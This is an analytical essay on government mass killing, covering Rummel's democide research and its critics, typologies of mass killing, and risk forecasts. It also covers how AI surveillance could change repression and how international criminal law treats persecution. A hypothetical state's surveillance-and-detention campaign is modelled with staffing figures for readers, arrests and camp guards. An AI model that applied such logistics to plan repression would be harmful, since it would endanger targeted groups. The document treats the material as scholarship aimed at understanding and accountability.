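Rummel thought that power was necessary for mass murder but that a trigger was also needed. A government that has grown much stronger than some group it fears or despises waits for an excuse, such as a war, an attempted coup or an assassination. In a democracy people belong to overlapping groups with different interests, officials leak, and journalists investigate, so it is hard for an elite to unite behind a plan to kill its own citizens.

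Democracies also kill foreigners. Rummel counted the American and British bombing of German and Japanese cities as democide, along with American massacres in the Philippines and French killings in Algeria. He argued that these cases support his principle, because soldiers and officials acted behind censorship and lies, where nobody could restrain them. By his original count, democide by democracies killed roughly 2 million people, about 1 percent of the century's deaths from war and democide.

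The colonial revision puts this share in doubt. Britain and France had elected parliaments while they ruled their colonies. If even a tenth of the 50 million deaths Rummel added occurred under such governments, democracies killed 7 million people, not 2 million. This is consistent with Rummel's theory, since colonial subjects had no vote and their rulers had almost unchecked power over them. But the theory then depends on how much power a government has over a particular population, which can't be determined just from whether the country is a democracy. A democracy that uses AI to watch a minority or an occupied people may have unchecked power over them.

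*Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (Rummel 1995) presents the statistical case. Rummel identified 432 state regimes between 1900 and 1987, of which 141 had committed some democide. He scored regimes from 0 to 9 on both democracy and totalitarian control, then combined the scores into a single measure of power. A regime with no democratic features and complete control over society would score 18. He then tested whether this measure predicted killing better than two dozen other variables, including ethnic diversity, wealth, education, culture and involvement in war.

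The power measure was the best predictor of how many of its own people a regime killed. Six indicators, including power, war deaths and deaths in rebellions, accounted for almost three quarters of the variation in total democide among 214 state regimes. Power did not predict how many foreigners a regime killed.

Dulić's criticism damages this analysis less than it damages the totals. Rummel used the logarithm of each death toll, so a regime that killed 1 million people is one step above one that killed 100,000. The Soviet Union's 62 million is at 7.8 on this scale. If the real number were 10 million, it would be at 7.0, still close to the top. Even large random errors would not remove the pattern. A consistent bias could weaken it, for example if émigrés and anti-communist writers exaggerated communist killings more than other authors exaggerated killings by right-wing dictators.

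### Harff's objection

Harff accepts that autocracies kill more often than democracies but thinks Rummel treated this tendency as a law. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. She considers Uzbekistan a similar case. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989 and 1990 when it authorised military squads to hunt down members and suspected supporters of the People's Liberation Party, which had started a second rebellion. The squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people. Harff concludes that a regime's power is "a permissive condition, not a root cause" of mass violence.

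Harff looks for other causes. In her own research, regimes with an ideology that excludes part of the population often turned to mass killing, and regimes based on an ethnic minority were especially likely to use genocidal methods against the majority. Other scholars she cites found that genocides often follow an abrupt change of rulers, and that mass killing is most likely in civil wars in which the regime faces a major armed challenge. One of those scholars, Benjamin Valentino, gives regime type a smaller role than Rummel does. Harff still found that, among states that had collapsed into serious internal conflict, autocracies were three and a half times more likely than democracies to commit genocide or politicide if the other risk factors were present. She also warns that failed attempts at democracy contributed to mass murder in Rwanda and Burundi.

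She wrote that, as far as she knew, Rummel had never reported a test of his thesis, and that he could have used Polity, a standard dataset on political systems. But the 1995 article is such a test, and some of its scores come from Polity. Her counterexample of Saudi Arabia is also weaker than it seems. Rummel noted that an absolute monarchy can concentrate political power even more than the Soviet Union did, while leaving religion, families and business largely alone. He meant his measure to capture control over society as a whole, and on that measure he expected traditional autocracies to kill less.

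Sri Lanka is a harder case for Rummel because the victims were citizens and the government was elected. He could argue that an armed rebellion gives soldiers unchecked power where they operate, much as he argued about democracies at war. But if any government that kills on a large scale is judged to have had unchecked power at that moment, no case could refute his principle.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of data. Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago compared Rummel's dataset with Harff's in *Explaining the Onset of Mass Killing, 1949–87* (2010). With Rummel's broad category, autocracies, especially communist ones, were significantly more likely to begin mass killing. With Harff's narrower category of genocide and politicide, the effect of autocracy was no longer statistically significant. This difference remained when they lowered the threshold for a mass killing from 10,000 deaths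 a year to a single death. State power may therefore explain government killing in general better than it explains attempts to destroy a particular group.

### Two ways surveillance could change killing

Surveillance increases the kind of power that Rummel thought most dangerous, because it extends a government's reach into private life. Yet a government with good information has less need to kill at random. In *State of Repression* (2018), a study of Iraq under Saddam Hussein, the political scientist Lisa Blaydes argues that the regime punished particular people where it had good information and whole communities where it knew little about individuals. In the Kurdish north, for example, it destroyed villages and gassed civilians. Sheena Greitens found a similar pattern in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) for Taiwan, where state violence fell after Chiang Kai-shek's government unified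 its security agencies and built a network that reached further into society.

Better information can also help a government that wants to kill every member of a group. The Netherlands had a thorough population register when Germany occupied it in 1940, and Dutch officials had designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. About three quarters of the country's Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians also cite other causes, including the type of German administration and the lack of places to hide, so the register explains only part of the difference.

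Which effect is stronger depends on what the government wants. Suppose 20,000 of the 2 million people in the example state's minority, or 1 percent, are organising opposition. The system flags 300,000 people, including 90 percent of the organisers, or 18,000 people. The other 282,000, or 94 percent of the list, are not organisers. If the government means to detain everyone on the list, a more accurate system that found the same 18,000 organisers with a list of 30,000 would spare 270,000 people from detention.

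Now suppose the government means to shoot every organiser it can identify. Its informers used to find 2,000 of them and the accurate system finds 18,000, so the improvement that spared 270,000 people from detention leads to 16,000 more deaths. Accuracy reduces harm to bystanders but increases harm to the people the government is targeting.

### What studies of surveillance have found

Anita Gohdes examined this trade-off during the Syrian civil war in *Repression Technology* (2020). The Syrian government controlled the country's internet and could cut off individual regions. Gohdes collected records of killings and used software to sort the written descriptions into targeted killings, in which the victims were chosen individually or for some specific characteristic, and untargeted ones, such as deaths from shelling. The government killed people both where the internet was accessible and where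 access was limited, but a larger share of its violence was targeted where the internet was accessible. She argues that the network supplied the government with intelligence about its opponents. However, the government may have cut the internet in places it was about to bombard, so the pattern doesn't prove that surveillance changed its methods.

Local police forces in China acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compares how counties changed after they received the systems with how other counties changed over the same period, which removes any fixed differences between them. Counties with the new systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and spent less on public services. Xu argues that a government that doesn't know who its enemies are has to keep everyone content. Once it can identify them, it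 can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

Xu's results weigh against the hope that surveillance makes dictatorships gentler. In his study, surveillance led the state to arrest more people and provide less schooling and health care. He did not measure killing.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three colleagues, matches some 9,000 incidents of unrest in China with records of nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more face recognition software. Beraja and his colleagues used the weather to test whether the software reduced protests, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather led to fewer protests in places that had already bought a lot of the software than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products, including commercial ones, so repression also helped to build the industry.

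Protests can fall because the police arrested the organisers, or because people stayed at home expecting to be identified. This deterrence would leave almost no trace in records of deaths or detentions. It would also remove one of the triggers for killing that Rummel describes, because governments often begin killing in response to a rebellion. A government that prevents rebellion may therefore kill fewer people and still have complete control.

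Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman describe such rulers in *Spin Dictators* (2022). They found that dictators who took power recently killed fewer political opponents and held fewer political prisoners, on average, than those who took power in the mid-twentieth century. Many now imitate democracy, manipulate the news and prosecute critics for crimes such as tax evasion. Guriev and Treisman attribute the change mainly to better education and closer international ties, which make open terror more damaging to the rulers who use it. Surveillance makes the newer style easier but did not create it. They acknowledge that some rulers, including Vladimir Putin, have returned to ruling openly through fear.

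None of these four studies estimates how many people a government would have killed without surveillance, and all of them cover systems older than today's language models. More recent evidence shows that surveillance has become cheaper, but not yet that its outcomes have changed. Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse describes the Chinese religious affairs office that replaced its teams of analysts, but nobody outside the office knows what happened to the people it investigated.

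### Amodei on orders and refusals

Amodei has people like those analysts in mind when he argues that AI would free autocracies from needing people who might refuse orders. He worries most about fully autonomous weapons, because they could let one person or a handful of people command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He extends the argument to democracies, whose safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on citizens depend partly on how many people would have to take part.

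He offers no historical evidence that refusals have held dictators back, but some exists. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. On 9 October that year about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had police and soldiers ready, but local officials did not order them to attack, and the regime collapsed within weeks. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. One of their explanations is that soldiers and police are more likely to change sides when the crowd is unarmed.

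Senior officials can also refuse. Rummel wrote in his message about the famine that Mao tried to take still more food from the peasants until a meeting of 7,000 leading Communists overruled him. By the time they met in 1962, tens of millions of people had starved.

Refusals often fail, too. A court martial sent Xu Qinxian to prison, and his army entered Beijing under another commander. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes how a battalion of German reserve policemen shot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Their commander first offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at once. Others dropped out during the shooting, but Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of those called on to shoot continued until the end. Rummel also doubted that human feeling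 reliably limits killing. He wrote that neighbours have killed neighbours, and fathers their sons, in the service of a government.

Mass killing does not need many willing people either. About 30 SS men and 100 auxiliary guards ran the Treblinka death camp, where some 800,000 people died. Surveillance used to need far more people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in 60.

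By a rough calculation, AI would help the example state most by reading messages. If each of the 2 million members of the minority sends 20 messages a day, and one official can read 2,000, the state needs 20,000 readers. Arresting 150,000 people in 150 days takes 1,250 officers, in 250 teams of five that each make four arrests a day. The camps need 5,000 guards, one for every 30 detainees. The state therefore needs 26,250 people to cooperate. Software that did all the reading would reduce this by 76 percent, to 6,250, without any autonomous weapons.

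The 20,000 readers would have been the first to learn whom the state was looking for, and any of them could have warned a target, leaked a list or quietly ignored a message. The police and guards who remain can still refuse, but each sees only one arrest or one camp. Today's software already replaces many of the people who could obstruct a campaign of detention or testify about it afterwards. Amodei's stronger claim, that an autocracy could do without human cooperation entirely, depends on machines that can also make the arrests and guard the camps.

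AI companies can refuse to serve a government, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they cut off users who were building surveillance tools. But refusal doesn't stop a government that runs a model on its own computers.

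## Typologies of mass killing by state actors

Rummel's single category, democide, let him add up the deaths that governments cause, but a total doesn't show why one government shoots villagers and another starves a city. Typologies are meant to help explain such differences. They group the cases that fit a definition by the killers' motive, the kind of victim or the method of killing, on the assumption that similar cases have similar causes. For example, an army that kills villagers because it can't tell which of them feed the guerrillas has less reason to kill once the war ends, while an army that kills them to clear land for settlers may go on after it has won.

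Scholars disagree about how to group mass killings. Karas (2022), in *On Mass Killings Generally and Consolidative Mass Killings Specifically*, says this is because nobody can sort cases by cause without already knowing something about the causes. Most people call Iraq's campaign against its Kurds in the late 1980s genocide, but Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, calls it politicide because the regime targeted the rural supporters of two Kurdish parties while other Kurds served in its army and bureaucracy. Karas groups Saddam Hussein's chemical attacks on the Kurds with the bombing of Hiroshima, as attempts to force an opponent to surrender.

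### Valentino's strategic types

In *Final Solutions*, Benjamin Valentino (2013) defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. He includes deaths from hunger, disease and exhaustion if the killers deliberately took away people's food or worked or marched them to death.

Benjamin Valentino argues that ethnic hatred, undemocratic government and social breakdown explain less about mass killing than people assume. His 2001 dissertation, *Final solutions*, traced the decision to kill to "a relatively small group of powerful political or military leaders", who can often carry it out without active public support. These leaders treat killing as a way to achieve an important goal or remove a threat, and usually adopt it after other methods have failed.

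Valentino divides policies of mass killing into two classes, each with three main types. In dispossessive mass killing, leaders want to take away a group's property, land or way of life. In coercive mass killing, they want to make an enemy or a conquered population submit.

| Class | Type | What the leaders want | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispossessive | Communist | To remake society by seizing property and breaking the classes that own it | Soviet collectivisation of farms in the early 1930s |
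| Dispossessive | Ethnic | To rid the country of an ethnic, national or religious group | The Armenian genocide, 1915 to 1918 |
| Dispossessive | Territorial | To clear land for settlers or annexation | Germany's killing of the Herero and Nama in south-west Africa, 1904 to 1907 |
| Coercive | Counterguerrilla | To cut guerrillas off from the civilians who support them | The Soviet war in Afghanistan, 1979 to 1989 |
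| Coercive | Terrorist | To bomb or starve civilians until their side gives in | The Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War |
| Coercive | Imperialist | To conquer other peoples and put down their resistance | Japan's conquests in East Asia, 1910 to 1945 |

Elected governments ordered the bombing of Japan, which helps to explain why Valentino doubts that regime type explains mass killing. His theory also supports the view that mass killing never needed many willing people, so by removing the need for them, AI would remove a smaller obstacle than Amodei expects.

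Gregory Stanton, in a review of *Final Solutions*, objects that Valentino's choice of cases favours his thesis, since five of the eight are politicides and only three are genocides. Stanton also thinks that Valentino underrates hatred. In Guatemala, for example, the army wiped out whole Mayan villages, and a fight against communist guerrillas became a war on an ethnic group. Valentino regards the Armenian genocide as a last resort after deportation had failed, but Stanton replies that the Turks used deportation into the Syrian desert to kill. His best point is that leaders may rationally choose killing as a means to a Europe without Jews, but strategy can't explain why anyone wanted that. Valentino's types therefore describe what leaders did with their hatreds and ambitions better than where these came from.

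Karas notes that Valentino's scheme, by Valentino's own account, doesn't cover the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, in which the army and its allies destroyed the Communist Party. Karas groups these with Burundi in 1972, Ethiopia in 1977 and Rwanda in 1994 in his own "consolidative" type. He argues that in each case a closed military elite was competing with a mass political organisation for control of the state, and killed to keep it. Valentino classes Rwanda as an ethnic killing, alongside the Holocaust.

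### Genocide, politicide and Fein's motives

Harff and the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr sorted cases by type of victim. Their 1988 article, *Toward empirical theory of genocides and politicides*, was an early attempt to identify and measure every case since 1945. Harff later defined both crimes as sustained policies by which a government, or a rival authority in a civil war, intends to destroy a group in whole or in part. The killers define the group mainly by ethnicity, religion or nationality in a genocide, and mainly by its opposition to them in a politicide.

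Many cases fall between genocide and politicide. Of the 37 episodes Harff lists for 1955 to 2001, she labels only five as genocide alone and 13 as "politicide with communal victims", meaning that the state attacked members of an ethnic or religious group because of their politics. By her reasoning about the Kurds, the example state would fit this mixed category if it set out to destroy the minority's dissenters, since it did not flag 1.7 million other members.

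The sociologist Helen Fein sorted genocides by motive in 1984, and Harff uses her terms. In ideological genocides, a new elite kills in pursuit of a purified society, as in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. In retributive genocides, the perpetrators punish a group for a rebellion or a struggle for power, usually during a civil war or soon after it. Despotic genocides target peoples who resist colonial or imperial rule, and developmental genocides target indigenous peoples who resist the settlement and exploitation of their land. Harff found that almost all cases since 1955 were ideological or retributive.

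Fein's typology distinguishes by motive between cases that look alike from outside. The example state's camps would be retributive if the minority had recently rebelled, and ideological if the government regarded the minority's faith as a disease in an otherwise healthy nation. A peace agreement might empty the camps in the retributive case, but in the ideological case the government would accept nothing short of the minority ceasing to exist as a group.

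### Harff's risk factors

Harff also looked for conditions that make genocide or politicide more likely. She compared 35 internal wars and regime collapses that led to one with 91 that did not, using conditions a year before the killing began. Six factors raised the odds:

- an autocratic government (3.5 times the odds);
- an earlier genocide or politicide in the country (3.4 times);
- little foreign trade relative to the size of the economy (2.6 times);
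- a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority (2.6 times);
- an exclusionary ideology, meaning a belief system that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating some categories of people (2.6 times);
- greater political upheaval over the previous 15 years (1.7 times).

The model estimated a 2.8 percent chance of genocide or politicide for a state in crisis with none of the six factors, and a 90 percent chance for one with all six. It correctly classified 26 of the 35 killings and 66 of the 91 other crises, so 25 of its 51 alarms were false. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett, 2011) tested the model against more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment. The paper also questioned the importance of two of the factors, earlier genocide and a minority elite.

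Harff's model can't estimate the risk in the example state, which has no war and no collapsing government. All but one of Harff's 37 episodes came during or just after a political upheaval, and *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reports that the overwhelming majority of mass atrocities happen during civil war. If surveillance lets a government stop rebellions before they start, the country will stay outside the group the model was built for, however badly the government treats the people it watches. Leaving the country out may be correct when forecasting mass killing, but it is a poor guide to repression.

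### Death thresholds

Valentino's threshold is high. Karas calls the usual minimum of 50,000 deaths arbitrary and notes that some scholars relax it to include cases with about 40,000. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, counts a mass killing when an armed group's deliberate actions kill at least 1,000 noncombatants in its own country within a year, and the victims belong to a group that the killers targeted. That group can be ethnic, religious, political or economic, or it can be the residents of certain villages. Harff sets no minimum and classified the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran under Ayatollah Khomeini as genocide, although in 2017 she put the number at a few thousand.

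The example state's 960 deaths are 1.9 percent of Valentino's threshold. Five years at the same rate would bring 4,800 deaths, less than a tenth of the threshold. The state is 40 deaths short of the Project's threshold, but the Project only counts deaths within 12 months. A government could therefore kill 960 people every year for a decade, 9,600 in total, without committing a mass killing by the Project's definition.

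The shortfall is 40 only if all the deaths count. The Project treats deaths from forced labour, forced relocation or the destruction of medical supplies as deliberate if the killers could reasonably have expected widespread death. An analyst might decide that they could not have expected it in camps where 0.6 percent of detainees died. Only the 60 shootings would then count, and the shortfall would be 940.

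Harff asks five questions instead of counting deaths. For the example state, the answer to the first four is yes, because it took part in actions that endanger life, it singled out members of a group, the victims can be identified as a group, and its policies caused prolonged mass suffering. The fifth question is whether the actions threaten the group's survival, which they do if they remove so many people that the group no longer functions socially or politically. The example state has detained 7.5 percent of the minority, so the answer depends on how many of the minority's leaders are in the camps.

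Harff requires a sustained policy. She left out the September 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut's Sabra and Chatilla camps because it was brief. The shortest episode on her list is Rwanda's, at about 100 days, so the example state's year of camp deaths is long enough to meet her requirement.

A threshold of 50,000 deaths excludes 14 of Harff's 37 episodes, even by the highest estimates. They include Chile after 1973, with 5,000 to 10,000 deaths, and Argentina after 1976, with 9,000 to 20,000. In both countries, military governments picked out individual opponents, abducted them and killed them in secret. Of the historical killings, these most resemble what a state could do with a list from a surveillance system.

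### Which types surveillance could serve

Surveillance software helps killers who must pick their victims out of a larger population, but it is almost useless to a government that intends to kill everyone in a place.

AI surveillance would change counterguerrilla killing more than any other type. Karas summarises a classification by Eelco van der Maat, who argues that indiscriminate violence can make strategic sense when a government is strong but can't tell who supports the guerrillas. The government then attacks the whole population that supplies their food and recruits. Software that reads messages and tracks phones could provide the missing information, and research on Iraq and Syria suggests that better-informed governments pick out individuals more often. More selective killing would spare many bystanders but not everyone around the guerrillas. Harff notes that killers in Latin American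 politicides often murdered left-wing activists' friends and relatives who took no part in politics. Software that scores people by their contacts would flag the same kinds of people.

How much AI surveillance would help a state remove an ethnic group depends on how easily the killers can already recognise its members. Rwandan identity cards recorded ethnicity, and in 1994 the killers murdered between 500,000 and 1 million people in about 100 days without any software. Converts from Judaism to Christianity, whom the Nazis treated as Jews, were harder to identify, so officials used parish and civil records to establish who their grandparents were. A platform that merges family records could trace ancestry for a whole population at once.

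Political purges also differ in how hard their targets are to find. Indonesia's Communist Party was legal in 1965 and its members were known to their neighbours, so the army hardly needed to search for them. Stalin's later purges aimed at suspected plotters inside the party and at officials who secretly colluded to falsify production figures. Karas describes how such purges relied on informants, loyalists and torture to find the culprits. Because tortured people name whomever they can think of, software that showed who was really in touch with whom would find more real networks, though leaders would still decide which of them to call sabotage.

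Surveillance would change territorial killing little, since a government that wants land for settlers wants everyone out of it. It would also change little about the bombing or blockade of cities, which puts pressure on an enemy by making all its civilians suffer. Imperialist killing is a mixed case. An occupying army that shoots hostages at random, as the German army did in Yugoslavia, could use surveillance to find actual resisters, but random reprisals frighten people partly because nobody can avoid them by staying out of the resistance.

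### Motive types without the killing

A state can pursue most of these goals without mass killing. It can remove a group by expelling it, or break an opposition by detaining its members. An analyst could therefore drop the death threshold and use the motive types to classify campaigns of surveillance and detention. The analyst would then classify the example state's detention of 150,000 people by what the state wanted to achieve.

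Valentino's own theory provides the best argument for this proposal. If leaders adopt killing after other methods have failed, their goal exists before the first death. Nazi Germany pressed its Jews to emigrate during the 1930s, and about 280,000 of some 523,000 had left by September 1939. The regime banned emigration only in October 1941, after mass shootings had begun in the occupied Soviet Union. An analyst could have classified the campaign by its goal, as ethnic and dispossessive, in 1938, before it met a threshold of 50,000 deaths.

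Cheaper surveillance strengthens the argument. If it lets leaders prevent rebellions instead of crushing them, lists of mass killings will omit a growing share of campaigns with the same motives.

The labels would also help investigators decide what evidence to look for. Suppose they know that the example state detained 150,000 people but not why. If it releases people once they have named members of an armed group, its motive resembles that of counterguerrilla killing. If settlers move into the detainees' houses, the motive is territorial. If it frees those who agree to emigrate and keeps the rest, it wants the minority gone. Investigators could observe any of these even if no one had been killed, and each suggests something different about when the state might stop.

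However, these types come from studies only or mostly of killings, and non-lethal campaigns may not divide in the same way. Some do fit the types. In August 1972 Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave the country, and his government handed many of their businesses to its supporters. At least 50,000 people left. The expulsion was plainly dispossessive and ethnic, although few people died.

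Other campaigns do not fit Valentino's typology. In the winter of 1984 to 1985, Bulgaria's communist government forced some 800,000 members of its Turkish minority to take Bulgarian names, and it punished people for speaking Turkish in public. It wanted the Turks to stay in the country but give up their Turkish identity. Valentino has no type for forced assimilation, perhaps because killing people does not assimilate them. Fein's definition of genocide comes closer because it includes preventing a group's biological and social reproduction, but it still requires an aim of physical destruction. Under apartheid, South Africa's pass laws controlled where black people could live and work, largely to supply white employers with labour. That motive does not fit the typology either, because the state needed the workers alive.

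A collection of massacres cannot show how often a detention campaign leads to one, so putting a campaign in the same type as the Armenian genocide may give the misleading impression that massacre is likely. Amin's regime expelled Uganda's Asians with few deaths, though by Harff's estimate it killed between 50,000 and 400,000 other people in the country. From 1942 the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent because it suspected they would help the enemy, a fear that has led other governments to mass murder.

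Types of mass killing can describe a state's aim, but they cannot yet support a prediction that it will kill. Harff compared crises that ended in mass killing with crises that did not. Researchers could apply her method to campaigns of mass detention to find out which motives most often preceded killing, but they would need a list of campaigns in which most of the detained survived.

With those limits, the proposal is worth adopting. It needs additional types for forced assimilation and control of labour, and it needs a new threshold because every government detains some people. The number of people detained or expelled, and their share of the group, would be a better basis for that threshold than deaths. In the example state, the figures are 150,000 people and 7.5 percent of the group.

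### China in the 2025–26 risk ranking

The Early Warning Project tries to anticipate mass killings. Its latest ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, came out on 15 December 2025. Myanmar, Chad and Sudan lead the list, India is fourth and China is 27th. The Project treats the top 30 as high-risk.

A country can rank high for risk of mass killing without being likely to experience one. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that the Project ranked 168 countries and gave India a 7.5 percent chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026. China's estimated risk can't be higher than India's. The ranking covers killings by rebels and militias as well as governments, so it doesn't predict who would be responsible.

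The researchers look for countries that resemble past cases in which mass killing began within two years. They use 38 variables, including population size, infant mortality, coup attempts, censorship, freedom of religion and the share of the population that faces discrimination. Population size is likely to matter because the threshold is a thousand deaths in any country, which is one person in 1.4 million in China but about one in 8,000 in Laos.

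None of the variables measures surveillance. The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* explains that the model uses only factors with reliable data for nearly all countries over many years, because mass killing is so rare that researchers need decades of cases to find a pattern. A technology that only a few governments have recently adopted doesn't have such data. If AI has made mass killing more or less likely in China, the ranking would reflect that only through changes in other measures, such as censorship.

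The ranking also cannot detect a campaign that stays below its threshold. If a government detained a million people and fewer than 1,000 died in any 12 months, the Project would record no mass killing, though the repression could raise the country's estimated risk of one. The historical data would also omit killings that a state managed to hide. The definition covers only deaths within the killers' own country, so it excludes people an army kills abroad.

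These gaps can affect policy. The US Global Fragility Act of 2019 names the Project's assessment among the lists the president can use to choose priority countries. In *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*, the Project calls the results a starting point for discussion, and it supplements them with a public forecasting pool and a yearly survey. Forecasters in the pool can consider information that the statistical model cannot use, such as a new police database or a sudden wave of arrests.

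## Persecution and genocide without killing

Death tolls and forecasts of mass killing leave out people whom the example state watched or detained but did not kill. International criminal law can cover these people because persecution is a crime against humanity that requires no deaths, and genocide does not always require killing either.

### The elements of persecution

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. States adopted its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021 edition), in 1998. Article 7(1) lists eleven crimes against humanity, including persecution (h). Article 7(2)(g) defines persecution as severely and intentionally depriving people of fundamental rights, in breach of international law, because of their group's identity.

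The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), which helps judges to interpret the Statute, divides persecution into six elements. A prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused severely deprived one or more people of fundamental rights, contrary to international law;
2. the accused chose them because of a group's identity, or targeted the group as such;
3. the ground was political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious or gender-based, or another that international law universally forbids;
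4. the conduct had a connection with another act listed in article 7(1), or with another crime that the Court can try;
5. the conduct was part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population;
6. the accused knew this or intended it.

A single victim is enough if the accused acted as part of a larger attack.

Locking up 150,000 people for what they wrote is plainly a severe loss of liberty, but reading their messages is a harder case. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence, but governments may lawfully intercept some messages. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states can intercept communications in bulk, but found against Britain because its safeguards were too weak. The example state's officials are violating the right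 to privacy if nobody independent checks what they read. It is uncertain whether judges would consider that violation severe enough for a conviction, and no international court has convicted anyone of persecution for surveillance alone.

A prosecutor would probably charge the whole campaign of persecution rather than individual acts. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Kupreškić* (2000) that judges should weigh acts of persecution together. In *Brđanin* (2004), it found that Bosnian Serb authorities had persecuted Muslims and Croats partly by denying them jobs, freedom of movement, fair legal process and proper medical care.

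On this approach, the surveillance and the camps are parts of one crime. The 150,000 people whom the system flagged but the police did not detain would also be victims if they lost a passport or a job because of the flag. The 1.7 million people whom it never flagged, 85 percent of the minority, each lost less than a detainee did, but they lost their privacy, and many presumably stopped writing what they thought.

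The example state read the minority's messages and nobody else's, so it selected all 2 million people by ethnicity. It also selected the 300,000 it flagged on a second ground, religious if the software searched for signs of prayer and political if it searched for dissent. The Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges explained in *Krnojelac* (2003) that a Serb whom persecutors mistake for a Muslim is still a victim of persecution. The same is true of a detainee whom the software wrongly marked as a dissident.

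The government would answer that it was looking for terrorists and that identity played no part. Prosecutors can look for evidence against this in a scoring system's settings or a language model's written instructions, whereas a policeman's prejudice may leave no record. An instruction to flag people who pray five times a day would be direct evidence of discriminatory grounds, as would logs showing that officials never ran the system on the majority.

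The connection with another crime is easy to prove here, because the system selected the people whom the police imprisoned, and article 7 lists imprisonment in violation of fundamental rules of international law. If the state had read the messages but detained nobody, there would be no connection and therefore no crime. Some states that negotiated the Statute feared that without this requirement prosecutors would treat ordinary discrimination as a crime against humanity. The Yugoslav tribunal's statute did not contain the requirement, and its judges held in *Kupreškić* that customary international law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, does not require the connection either.

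An "attack" means that people commit the listed acts many times under a policy of a state or organisation, which must actively promote or encourage the attack. It need not involve soldiers. A camp system for 150,000 people needs budgets, buildings and orders, so the example state could hardly deny having a policy. A provincial police chief who misused the software to settle personal scores would not be acting under such a policy.

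The sixth element, on knowledge of the attack, limits who can be convicted. An official need not have known the details of the plan or personally judged the loss of rights to be severe. The minister who set the flagging threshold and received the daily camp figures knew about the attack, but an analyst who believed the lists were for a census did not.

Prosecutors already use persecution as a main charge. In July 2025 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for two Taliban leaders, Haibatullah Akhundzada and Abdul Hakim Haqqani, for persecuting women, girls, people who did not conform to Taliban rules on gender, and people the Taliban saw as allies of women and girls. The judges cited severe losses of education, privacy, family life, movement and expression.

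### The prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes

On 3 December 2025 the International Criminal Court's prosecutors published a policy on crimes committed or assisted with digital technology. According to ASIL, the American Society of International Law, it is the first major policy by an international prosecuting authority on how new technology affects its work. The policy creates no new crimes, and Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the Court's jurisdiction stays the same. GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes* quotes the prosecutors' promise to treat these cases "on an equal basis with other types of criminality" and to pursue those who facilitate such crimes as well as those who commit them. ASIL adds that the prosecutors discuss artificial intelligence and see a need to understand how autonomous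 systems affect responsibility.

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, released for comment in March 2025, gives the example of a campaign of persecution against an ethnic and religious group that consists partly of mass electronic surveillance of every aspect of its members' daily lives. It lists privacy, expression and participation in public affairs among the rights that can be taken away by digital means. It also interprets the connection requirement loosely. The persecution as a whole must have a factual link with at least one other crime, but each intercepted message does not need its own link.

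Under the draft, the example state's surveillance may amount to persecution even if national law authorised it or the software worked as its makers intended. The state's officials could not use either fact as a defence.

*Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House after the final policy, gives a similar example in which officials strip women of their civil rights, authorise violence to enforce the discriminatory laws, and use mass surveillance to make sure nobody evades them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that its comments on the draft also gave surveillance of a religious or ethnic community as an example. In all these examples the surveillance serves a wider attack. The prosecutors expected most cases to mix digital and physical conduct, but thought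 a purely digital attack was possible in principle.

The prosecutors' draft policy would not bind judges, and when they wrote it nobody had yet argued the subject in detail before the Court. Freeman (2026), in *Persecution by Other Means*, treats Mexico as the first test. According to a new report, the Mexican government's treatment of journalists between 2018 and 2024 may be grounds for a persecution investigation. Researchers had earlier found Pegasus spyware on the phones of Mexican journalists, and then president Andrés Manuel López Obrador denied that his government spied on the press. Journalists are not an ethnic or religious group, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the government targeted them on political grounds. The prosecutor would also need to connect the government's conduct to the murders of dozens of journalists in Mexico in those years, or to some other listed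 crime. This would be harder, because criminal gangs are suspected of many of the killings.

### States outside the Court's reach

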